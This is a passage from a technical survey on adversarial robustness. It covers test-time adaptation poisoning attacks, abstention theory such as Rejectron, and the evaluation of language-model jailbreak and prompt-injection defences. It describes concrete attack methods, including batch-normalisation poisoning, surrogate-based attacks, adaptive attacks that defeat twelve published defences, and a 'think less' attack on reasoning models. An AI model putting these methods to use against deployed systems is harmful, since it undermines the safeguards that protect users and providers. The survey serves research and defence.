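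An earlier version of the work by Chen and colleagues reported a similar gain, from 41.06% to 53.53%, for a defence that combined adversarial training with matching the features of training and test images. This defence uses the test batch, but some of the gain may have come from the attacker not knowing the final network. The researchers warned that the defence needs a lot of computation.

### What retraining costs

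Transductive adversarial training is extraordinarily expensive. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 110 epochs on 50,000 images, which makes 5.5 million training examples. Half of these were perturbed images, each of which took ten PGD steps to produce. The total comes to about 33 million gradient computations:

5.5 million × ½ × 10 + 5.5 million = 33 million

If one retraining covers the entire test set of 10,000 images, the defender performs 3,300 gradient computations per image. Each takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction, so the defence needs about 10,000 times as much computation as classifying the images with a static network, and about 20 times as much as the most compute-intensive purifier that Croce and colleagues tested. Using batches of 128 images, the size dent+ used, would multiply the computation by almost 80.

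The attacker may need much less computation in the long run. They had to train ten networks, but if the defender's training doesn't depend on the test images, the attacker can reuse the same ten for every later batch, while the defender has to train a new network each time.

Training several networks in advance and keeping them secret would take less compute. This should work about as well against an attacker who submits a single batch, because the attacker knows just as little about the network. But attackers would learn more about the networks with each query, and any network that leaked would be an ordinary white-box target. This amounts to a moving-target defence, and attackers often evaded those in the malware study by Rashid and Such. The test also used a small network, ResNet-20, so it's unclear whether fresh randomness would add nine points to a network as robust as the RobustBench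 leader.

### How one user's images affect another's

A static network classifies each image independently, so an attacker can only change the predictions on images that they submit. If the network learns from a shared batch, the attacker's images can also change the predictions on other images in that batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to exploit this in methods designed for corrupted images, including tent. Dent updates the same kind of layer, so it might have the same weakness.

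An attacker's easiest route is through batch normalisation, because malicious images change the mean and standard deviation that the network applies to the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains 190 ordinary images, and one feature has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across them. An image with a value of 1.2 gets a normalised value of (1.2 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.40. If an attacker adds ten images with a value of 7, the mean rises to 1.3 and the standard deviation to about 1.40, so the same image gets (1.2 − 1.3) / 1.40 = −0.07. The later layers now receive a negative value instead of a positive one, although the image itself is unchanged. A real network has many batch normalisation layers, and each passes the disturbance on to the next.

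An attacker can also exploit the parameter updates, because the malicious images contribute to the loss that the network minimises. The full attack is again a bilevel problem. Wu and colleagues simplified it by ignoring the parameter updates and attacking only the batch statistics, so the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

Each test batch contained 200 corrupted images. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the network assign a randomly chosen wrong label to one particular image belonging to someone else. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

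| Dataset | Malicious images in batch | Success, batch statistics only | Success, tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

On ImageNet, an attacker who controlled 5% of the batch almost always succeeded. When the attacker instead aimed to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious images in the batch raised tent's error rate on the other images from 45.5% to 75.0%.

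In these tests the malicious images could look like anything, so an inspector might notice them. But the attack still succeeded almost every time with 32 malicious images that each differed from an ordinary image by at most 8/255. The attacker can also hide the effect by adding a term that preserves the other predictions. Wu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and kept the success rate above 75% while reducing accuracy on the other images by only about two percentage points.

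The weakest part of this demonstration is its assumption that the attacker knows the model's current parameters and can see all the other images in the batch, including the target. A malicious insider might have this access, but an ordinary customer of a cloud service would not.

### Poisoning without seeing other people's images

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* examined a more realistic attacker, who knows the original network but can't see its current parameters or anyone else's images. The attacker has to submit malicious images while the service is running, and can't estimate a gradient by querying the same image repeatedly, because the model changes with each query.

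To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the model's answers to their queries. They then perturb their images against the surrogate while keeping the images' internal features close to those of ordinary images. If the malicious images resemble everyone else's, an update that makes the network worse on the malicious images should also make it worse on the others.

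The researchers used two kinds of malicious image. High-entropy images make the network give similar probabilities to the wrong classes, which produces large, misleading updates. Low-entropy images make the network confident in one wrong class, so they can get past a filter that ignores images with uncertain predictions. The table gives error rates on other users' heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Without adaptation, the network's error rate on these images is 43.8%.

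| Adaptation method | No attack | Earlier attack, restricted access | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Wu and colleagues' earlier attack barely affects most of the methods once it is modified to let the attacker see only their own images. The access it originally assumed was therefore important. The researchers conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed.

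That is true of CoTTA and ROID, which average their updates over time and lost less than three points under any attack in the table, but not of tent, whose error rate under the high-entropy attack was 30 points higher than if the network had never adapted. EATA skips uncertain images, which helped against the high-entropy attack but left it exposed to the low-entropy one, just as confident errors had defeated dent.

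Hiding the current parameters gave tent no real protection. The high-entropy attack caused an error rate of 73.9% with the surrogate and 73.6% with the live model. This is evidence against relying on hidden state as a defence, at least when the state changes slowly enough for an attacker to imitate it from ordinary answers.

The results also depend on the data. On corrupted ImageNet images, the high-entropy attack raised tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still slightly below the 82.1% error rate of the network without adaptation. ROID's error rate rose by more than six points under the worst attack, so averaging the updates doesn't remove the risk.

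*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends these attacks to a federated system, in which many users adapt a model and a server regularly combines their updates. An attacker without access to the current parameters or the other users' images could still do substantial damage, and the damage increased when the server combined updates more often.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a stealthier attack, which uses the updates to make a clean model misclassify only inputs that carry a particular trigger. The model's other predictions look normal, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would probably miss the change. Planting such a backdoor normally requires tampering with the training data or the parameters before deployment, but this attack needs no access to either.

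### Limiting the damage

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to protect the batch statistics. Starting from an adversarially trained network helped a lot when there were only a few malicious images, but 32 of them in a batch of 200 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They also tried mixing the test batch's statistics with those stored during training, which the attacker can't influence. Giving the stored values a weight of 60% barely reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Combining this with adversarial training reduced the success rate of 20 malicious images on ImageNet to about 20%.

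In the one-feature example, the attacker needs a value above 5 in each of the ten images to make the normalised value negative. If the stored mean is also 1.0, mixing raises this threshold to 11. Mixing therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible, and the attacker can compensate by adding more images. Wu and colleagues say the same of their mitigations in general.

*MedBN* (2024) replaces the usual batch normalisation with a version designed to withstand malicious images, and reports large improvements when other adaptation methods use it. Robust statistics are a natural choice because ten extreme values in a batch of 200 can move the mean a long way but hardly affect the median. Robust statistics are less obviously useful against malicious images whose features closely resemble ordinary ones, or against attacks on the parameter updates.

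Besides the filtering and averaging described earlier, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* suggests occasionally undoing the updates to randomly chosen parameters by restoring their original values. This is a milder form of dent's reset, but even a full reset doesn't protect the other images in the attacker's batch.

The most reliable protection is to stop adapting the model to different customers' images together. Wu and colleagues note that methods which adapt to a single image avoid the problem, although they usually perform worse. A provider could also give each customer separate batches and a separate copy of the adapted parameters, so that attackers could harm only their own results. Each copy would then have less data to learn from, and customers who send only a few images would gain little from adaptation.

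## When computing after the attack provably helps

The batch defences in the previous section had no guarantee that learning from attacked images would help, and mostly it didn't. In two settings, theorists have proved that a defender who computes after the attack does better than one who commits in advance, but image classifiers don't fit either setting well. In the first, the defender knows what kind of rule produces the correct labels and may decline to answer. In the second, the attacker's input contains a starting point from which the defender can compute a correct answer.

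### Declining to answer after seeing the batch

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can submit any input, however different from the training data. An ordinary classifier can't have a useful guarantee here, because it has no basis for labelling inputs unlike its training data. Abstaining on such inputs helps, but it doesn't stop the test-set attack if the rule for declining inputs is fixed in advance. The defender therefore needs to be able to abstain, and to see the unlabelled test batch before deciding which inputs to decline.

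The game has three steps:

1. The defender trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P.
2. The attacker receives n ordinary test inputs from P and replaces any number of them with arbitrary inputs. The attacker knows h, the training data, the correct labelling rule and the defender's algorithm.
3. The defender sees the altered batch without labels and chooses which inputs to reject. It uses h to label the rest.

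The error rate is the share of the altered batch that the defender answers wrongly. The rejection rate is the share of the original inputs that the defender's final rule would reject. It is measured on the original inputs because nobody could guarantee few rejections on the altered batch, which the attacker may have filled with inputs that no one could label.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most

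ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

whatever the attacker does. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers that the defender considers, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that split a number line at one point, with larger numbers always positive, d is 1. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, both rates are then at most 5.4%.

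### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

The algorithm behind this guarantee is Rejectron. After training h, it searches for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch.

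Suppose the inputs are numbers and the correct rule labels everything from 4.6 upwards as positive. The highest negative training example is 3 and the lowest positive one is 5, so the defender puts the boundary of h at 4. The attacker notices that h mislabels 4.3 and submits a batch of 40 copies of 4.3 and 60 ordinary numbers. One of the ordinary numbers lies between 3 and 4, and none lies between 4 and 5.

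Using h alone, the defender would get 40% of the batch wrong. Rejectron, with ε set to 5%, finds that a boundary at 5 fits the training data equally well and disagrees with h on all 40 copies. It therefore rejects everything from 4 up to 5. The boundaries that still fit the training data now disagree with h on at most one remaining number, or 1% of the batch, so the algorithm stops. It has made no errors and rejected no ordinary inputs.

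A short proof shows that errors are rare. Let f be the correct rule, which the defender doesn't know but assumes to be in the class. Both f and h fit the training data perfectly, so f is always one of the classifiers Rejectron could pick. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs not yet rejected, f would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

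Rejectron rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution. It also takes at most 1/ε rounds, so the final rule is simple enough for its behaviour on the training examples to generalise to new ones.

The missing label that undermined the general argument for moving last is not a problem for Rejectron, which never has to guess which labels are correct. If a batch contains too many inputs that the training data leaves undecided, Rejectron rejects them. It also withstands the composition objection because its bound on errors holds for every possible batch, even though it is deterministic and the attacker can predict exactly what it will reject.

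Unlike Goodfellow's memorisation defence, Rejectron recognises groups of slightly different mistakes, not only exact repeats. It also doesn't penalise honest users for sending duplicates of an input that the training data clearly covers.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class of limited flexibility and stays the same between training and testing. Rejectron also needs a procedure that, given any labelled dataset, finds the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on it. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both the training and test distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

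The number of examples is a bigger obstacle. A linear classifier for two classes of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs and a VC dimension of 3,073. The formula requires about 15 million labelled training images, and a test batch of the same size, to bring ε* down to 10%. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the bound is above 100% and therefore meaningless. A better proof might reduce these numbers, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some classes the errors and rejections together are at least a constant times √(d/n), even for the best possible algorithm. Halving this total therefore takes four times as many examples, whereas ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same source, takes about twice as many.

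The guarantee also permits a defence that is useless against small perturbations, because it limits rejections only for unaltered inputs. If an attacker slightly perturbs every image in the batch, as in most of the evaluations so far, the defender may reject the entire batch without violating the theorem. That could be acceptable for a filter that sends rejected images to a human moderator, but not for a car that has to read a road sign.

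Montasser and colleagues (2022) proved guarantees for a defender who sees a batch of test inputs with bounded perturbations. Gluch and colleagues summarise the result as a bound on robust error that grows linearly with the VC dimension. This setting is closer to the usual threat model, but the bound is unlikely to be informative for deep networks, which can fit almost any labelling of their training images and so have a high VC dimension.

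### URejectron on letters and traffic signs

URejectron, another version, chooses what to reject without using labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, instead of comparing other classifiers with h. It has almost the same guarantee and works with any number of classes, but it may reject more inputs unnecessarily, and its search is harder.

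Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected those it could clearly identify as test images. Half of the test set was ordinary letters. For the other half, they took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

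With a suitable threshold, the method had low error and rejection rates. SelectiveNet, a network that can abstain but doesn't look at the test batch, had an error rate of 76.78%. This figure presumably covers only the near-copies, since ordinary letters made up half of the set and SelectiveNet handled them almost perfectly. The experiment shows the value of seeing the batch, but an attack made of thousands of almost identical images is about the easiest kind to notice.

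*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* tested the same implementation on photographs of traffic signs, using the deep network ResNet18. URejectron worked as intended against images transferred from a PGD attack but failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient attack. The Carlini–Wagner images were so similar to clean ones that URejectron accepted them, and the network misclassified many of them.

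It also rejected harmless images. According to the paper's text, these had undergone minor changes such as a slight increase in brightness, and URejectron rejected all of them. (The caption of the corresponding figure instead attributes the images to a PGD attack, so the evidence for this failure is less clear.)

Neither failure contradicts the theorem. The theorem allows rejecting brightened photographs because they are not unaltered inputs from the training distribution. The accepted attack images would violate the error bound, but the bound does not apply to the simplified method, which replaces the search over pairs of classifiers with a single detector. Running the full search with deep networks would probably not help. Networks this flexible can agree on all the training images and disagree on almost any test image, so the search could reject nearly everything.

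### Published models, active defences and transferable attacks

Gluch and colleagues also allow arbitrary inputs, but they limit everyone's computation. They measure it by the size of a circuit, meaning its number of logic gates, which roughly corresponds to running time. This lets them ask whether computation after the attack can do something that computation before it can't. They compare three things:

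- **A published-model defence.** The defender trains a model and publishes it together with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The attacker studies both and then chooses an input, which the published model answers. The defender may keep the rule's random choices private.
- **An active defence.** The defender publishes a model and a rule in the same way, but does further computation after receiving the attacker's input and gives the result as the answer.
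- **A transferable attack.** The attacker sends an input without seeing any model. Every defender below a certain size often answers it wrongly, and none can reliably tell it from a natural input.

Both kinds of defence must be accurate on natural inputs. Against each attacker below a given size, the defence must also either answer mostly correctly or flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. Flagging at a different rate is a weaker requirement than detecting individual attacks, and it doesn't limit how often the defence flags natural inputs.

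If no transferable attack exists, it doesn't immediately follow that a good defence does. Each attack might fail against some defender without any single defender withstanding them all, as a published-model defence must.

### An attack or a defence for every classification task

Suppose a circuit of size about √S can learn a classification task. Then there is a transferable attack of size about S that works against all defenders of size up to about √S, or a published-model defence of size about S that withstands all attackers of size up to about √S, or both. The winning side has quadratically more computation, so if S is 10¹², the losing side is limited to about 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gluch and coauthors had proved a weaker version in 2025, which allowed a third outcome where the owner of a model can hide a watermark in it.

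The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between all small attackers and all small defenders. The defender's payoff for each pairing combines the probability of a correct answer with how well the defender distinguishes the attacker's inputs from natural ones. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves no longer matters if both sides may choose at random among their options, so the inequality behind the last-move argument becomes an equality.

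Each side also has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes about √S circuits, each of size about √S, so a single circuit of size about S can contain the whole mixture. This is why the proof needs a quadratic gap.

If the value of the game is low, the mixture of attackers defeats every small defender, so it is a transferable attack. If the value is high, the mixture of defenders does well against every small attacker, but the defender still has to turn it into a published model and a flagging rule. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model f and tosses a private coin to choose between two rules. One flags inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious, and the other flags inputs on which the mixture's label differs from f's. The two labels usually agree on natural inputs, but they differ more often if an attacker makes f err on inputs that the mixture labels correctly, which raises the flag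 rate.

The guarantees are numerically weak. For one choice of parameters, a transferable attack makes every small defender err at least 10% of the time, with flag rates within one percentage point of the natural rate. The alternative is a defence that either keeps the error rate below 25% or has a flag rate that differs by at least 0.005 percentage points. A difference that small satisfies the definition, but an operator would need very many queries to detect it.

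### A classification task that extra computation does not save

Gluch and colleagues give an example of a transferable attack based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each natural input contains the public key, a bit y and an encrypted copy of y. The correct label is whatever the encrypted copy decrypts to. On natural inputs this is always y, so the learner only has to read y.

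The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another, chosen independently. The visible bit is then wrong half the time. A defender who can't break the encryption can do no better than guessing, and can't tell that the two bits may differ. More computation at test time doesn't help unless it is enough to break the encryption.

They can add the same weakness to any classification task by attaching an encrypted bit to every input and reversing the correct label if that bit is 1. The bit is always 0 in natural data, so ordinary accuracy doesn't change, but an attacker can encrypt a random bit instead. The construction is contrived, since real photographs don't contain a bit that reverses their label, but it rules out any general theorem that enough ordinary computation after the attack makes a classifier robust.

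An active defence for classification also has no fundamental advantage over a published-model defence in this framework. If an active defence works, the defender can instead publish the initial model from that defence and put the extra computation into the flagging rule, which flags inputs on which the active and published answers disagree. Only one label can be correct, so an increase in disagreements shows that something is wrong. The resulting defence is about as large as the training and test-time parts of the active defence combined. It meets the definition of a published-model defence, although it still runs the flagging rule after the input arrives and may detect an attack without correcting the answer.

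### A task that defeats every published model

The separation between active and published-model defences therefore needs a generative task, in which an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues build such a task from a long sequential computation that running steps in parallel cannot substantially speed up.

Each input contains the state of the computation after some number of steps, called its level, and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer to an input of level ℓ is another proven state, at level ℓ + √ℓ or higher. For an input at level 100, for example, the answer must be at level 110 or higher. Since reaching a high level takes a lot of sequential work, a valid answer shows that someone has done that work. Anyone who receives a state can continue from it, but the proof doesn't help them reach much later states faster.

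Natural inputs have very low levels, because level ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ). This makes the task easy to learn, since a model can store a few states from further along and return one of them whenever it receives a natural input.

Half of the natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. Without encryption, a defender could flag high levels, which almost never occur naturally. The encryption is fully homomorphic, so a model can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and return an encrypted answer.

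An attacker can defeat any published model by feeding it its own answers. The attacker starts at level 1, asks the model for an answer, submits that answer as the next input, and continues. If each answer is valid but advances as little as possible, the levels are

1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16, 20, 25, …

The chain takes about 2√ℓ valid answers to reach level ℓ, and it reaches level 10,000 after 198. A defender limited to S training steps can't have supplied the model with states far beyond level S, so the model must eventually give an invalid answer.

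Storing only the most advanced state makes the attack even faster. If a model always answers with its state at level 10,000, the attacker gets that state after one question and sends it back. The model then needs a state at level 10,100 or higher, which it doesn't have.

The attacker then encrypts the input on which the model failed and submits it. Half the time, the attacker sends an unencrypted input instead, to match the mix of natural inputs. A defender without the decryption key can't distinguish these inputs from natural ones.

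A defender might publish a model that is deliberately poor on unencrypted inputs but better on encrypted ones. An attacker who tested only unencrypted inputs would then misjudge where the model fails. The task therefore uses identity-based encryption, which lets the attacker create encrypted inputs and hold their keys. The attacker can then run the whole chain on encrypted inputs, decrypt each answer and check its proof.

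An active defender can answer the input that defeats the published model. If it receives a state at level 10,000, it continues the computation for 100 steps and returns the result at level 10,100. If the input is encrypted, the defender does the same under encryption. It can't see the level, so it runs enough steps for the highest level the attacker could have reached. The attacker can't get much beyond level S, even using the published model, so about √S steps are enough.

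### The resource bounds

The next table gives the main bounds for a task built for a given S. S_E, the size of the circuit that evaluates the published model, must be much smaller than √S. The last column uses S = 10¹² and S_E = 1,000, and omits constants and factors that depend on input length.

| Computation | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training, for either defence | about S | 10¹² |
| One answer from the published model | S_E | 10³ |
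| Attack that defeats every published-model defence | about √S · S_E | 10⁹ |
| One answer from the active defence | about √S | 10⁶ |
| Largest attackers that the active defence withstands | about S | 10¹² |

In this example, the active defender uses only a millionth as much computation to answer as it used in training, yet it withstands attackers 1,000 times as large as the one that defeats every published model. The advantage comes from computing after the attack, when the defender can use these steps to extend the particular state that the attacker sent.

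The square root slightly understates how many steps the active defender needs. The theorem allows for small speedups of the sequential computation, which would let a circuit of size S reach a level somewhat above S. The defender then needs S^(1/(2η)) steps, where η is below 1 and measures how well the computation resists such speedups. With η = 0.9, the exponent is about 0.56 instead of 0.5.

The limit on S_E is essential because without it the defender could publish the whole test-time procedure as the model. The theorem therefore applies to defenders who can compute for longer when an input arrives than their published model is allowed to.

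Gluch and colleagues also prove a version that counts training examples instead of computation. Each example contains a digital signature that nobody can forge, and reaching a higher level requires proving knowledge of more signatures. An attacker with only slightly more than √K examples can make a published model trained on K examples err about a quarter of the time. An active defender who draws about √K new examples after the attack withstands attackers with up to K/4 examples. Unlike the batch defences for images, this defender receives fresh labelled data at test time.

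The first task also shows that the dichotomy for classification doesn't extend to generative tasks when the gap is less than quadratic. For this task, no published-model defence works, but no transferable attack exists either, because the active defender's test-time procedure withstands every attacker of size up to about S.

### How much this supports real dynamic defences

The separation theorem is strong evidence that computing after the attack can sometimes help, but much weaker evidence for the defences in the earlier sections. Those defences classify images, and the same framework allows no such separation for classification. The theorem also concerns arbitrary inputs, so it doesn't establish any advantage against small perturbations. It depends on several cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of identity-based fully homomorphic encryption and of computations that parallel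 processing can't speed up much.

The most important difference is that the active defender has a public rule for continuing the computation, and following it for enough steps always produces a correct answer. Dent and the purifiers have no such rule. They rely on substitute objectives, which an attacker can satisfy with the wrong label. A real task would be closer to the theorem's setting if the defender could derive answers by reliable steps, as in some mathematical problems.

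Gluch and colleagues regard their result as formal support for experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when given more time to compute. But they acknowledge that their active defender doesn't build on the published model. It works out the answer from the received input and would do equally well without the model. A reasoning model, by contrast, runs every extra step on the same trained parameters, with any weaknesses an attacker has found in them. It is still an open question whether any task requires reusing the trained model to get a robust answer.

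## Fixed safety training and test-time computation in language models

Developers usually protect a language model by training it to refuse harmful requests and then freezing its parameters. This is a static defence, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. Computation can be added after the attack arrives in two ways: the model can reason for longer before it answers, using the same parameters, or its provider can update a safeguard after noticing a new attack. Longer reasoning may help against the current prompt, while an update helps only against later ones.

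### What carries over from images to text

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. Both resemble adversarial examples, because the attacker searches for an input that makes a frozen model misbehave, but the search is harder to automate.

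A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. PGD can change a pixel slightly, but it can only replace one token with another. An attacker can use gradients to improve the embeddings, but the result usually matches no real token, and the nearest real token may have a very different effect. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Human experts often find the best attacks.

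Evaluators have no equivalent of AutoAttack for text, so a defence that survives automated attacks may still fail against an inventive human attacker.

Attacks on language models also have no agreed perturbation budget. For images, the budget is meant to preserve the correct label, but an answer can be dangerous whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text. They still have to exclude trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker has already written.

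Finally, evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it blocks exactly the answers that the judge would have counted as successes, and gets a nearly perfect score without necessarily being safe.

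Measured robustness is still only an upper bound on real robustness. The gap could be much larger for language models than for image models, because the inputs are unlimited and the methods for searching them are poor.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-evaluated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attack prompts, or generic automated attacks that used little computation. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, most of these rates rose above 90%.

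| Defence | Approach | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted parts of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
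| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks each input with a hidden test. The attacker could still redirect the model to a different task, and the model performed that task about as well as an undefended model.

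The changes are especially large for three defences. Against the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of injections, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

The rates aren't comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one with a different procedure and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. They also gave the attacker plenty of computation and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary one would. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

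Adversarial training, which works well for images, generates a fresh attack at every training step. The three failed defences were instead trained on attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues note that such training failed for image classifiers too.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing the prompt for its second run. An automated attack with no knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one with full knowledge, so secrecy helped somewhat but not nearly enough.

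People did even better than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. (This counts a test as broken if anyone managed it, which is the right measure for an attack that people can share.)

Commercial models have proved vulnerable too, so the problem isn't confined to academic defences. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), participants in another competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. We can't calculate a success rate from this total without the number of failed attempts.

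### Giving the model more time to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of this reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They didn't adversarially train the models for these tasks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

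A language model with fixed safety training that reasons before answering is static under the convention used for networks that stop early on easy images. One could also call the reasoning a change to the input, because the model reads its own steps before answering. The composition objection applies either way, and an attacker can probe the reasoning and the answer together as one system.

The clearest tests used mathematics, where an attack's success is unambiguous. Each prompt contained a problem and a marked passage that the attacker controlled and the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

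Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's effort and how long the target model reasoned. In one attack, effort was the length of a prompt full of misleading examples. In another, it was the number of attempts, up to 25, made by a second language model that learned from its failures. More effort raised the success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort, the rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer.

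Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a model that reasoned very little was too limited to follow the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded when the model reasoned a little more and failed when it reasoned much more.

A similar pattern appeared when the model answered questions from web pages with planted instructions. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

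Their closest equivalent to PGD let the attacker replace some of the embeddings directly and optimise them by gradient descent. This avoids the problem of discrete tokens, although ordinary users of a service can't do it. More reasoning helped the model resist the attack in nearly every task, but altering enough embeddings still worked well against the longest reasoning tested.

Even these gains may make longer reasoning look more robust than it is, though nobody has shown that they do. The attacker optimised the embeddings against reasoning that the model had written earlier, but the model writes new reasoning at test time. The gradient therefore does not account for how the reasoning changes in response to the attack, much as attacks on dent did not account for how the parameters changed.

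Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to violate its content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They produced 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried each level's prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
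| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, but the middle three were nearly the same. An average of 23 attempts would also do little to stop someone determined to get the answer.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

The main exception was harmful requests. An attacking model that could rephrase them freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading rather than the model. Many of the requests sought information with both legitimate and harmful uses, so answering might not have violated the policy once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent.

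This explanation is plausible, and it points to a limit of the method, because the reasoning that helps a model apply a clear rule can't settle what an unclear one means. However, the same researchers found an almost steady improvement on a fixed suite of 35 known jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues warn about this pattern of gains against fixed attacks but not against an adaptive attacker, so ambiguous policies may not be the whole explanation.

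Reasoning models also have their own weaknesses. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" attack that gets the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. A provider could at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

More reasoning helped on average, but at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical cases. The model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker might be able to cause this deliberately.

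Both models date from 2024 and have long since been superseded, so the exact figures say little about current systems.

### When the attacker can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue.

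When the evaluation considered only the final answer, the results agreed with the earlier ones. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from around 60% to 80%. Harmful requests were again the exception, as another model refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

Longer reasoning instead reduced robustness when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for secrets, harmful content or signs of following an injected instruction. For the model R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to injections fell from about 90% to below 20%. Robustness also fell in the tests involving secrets and, less sharply, in those involving harmful requests.

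A simple calculation explains why. If every token of visible reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of a leak within L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

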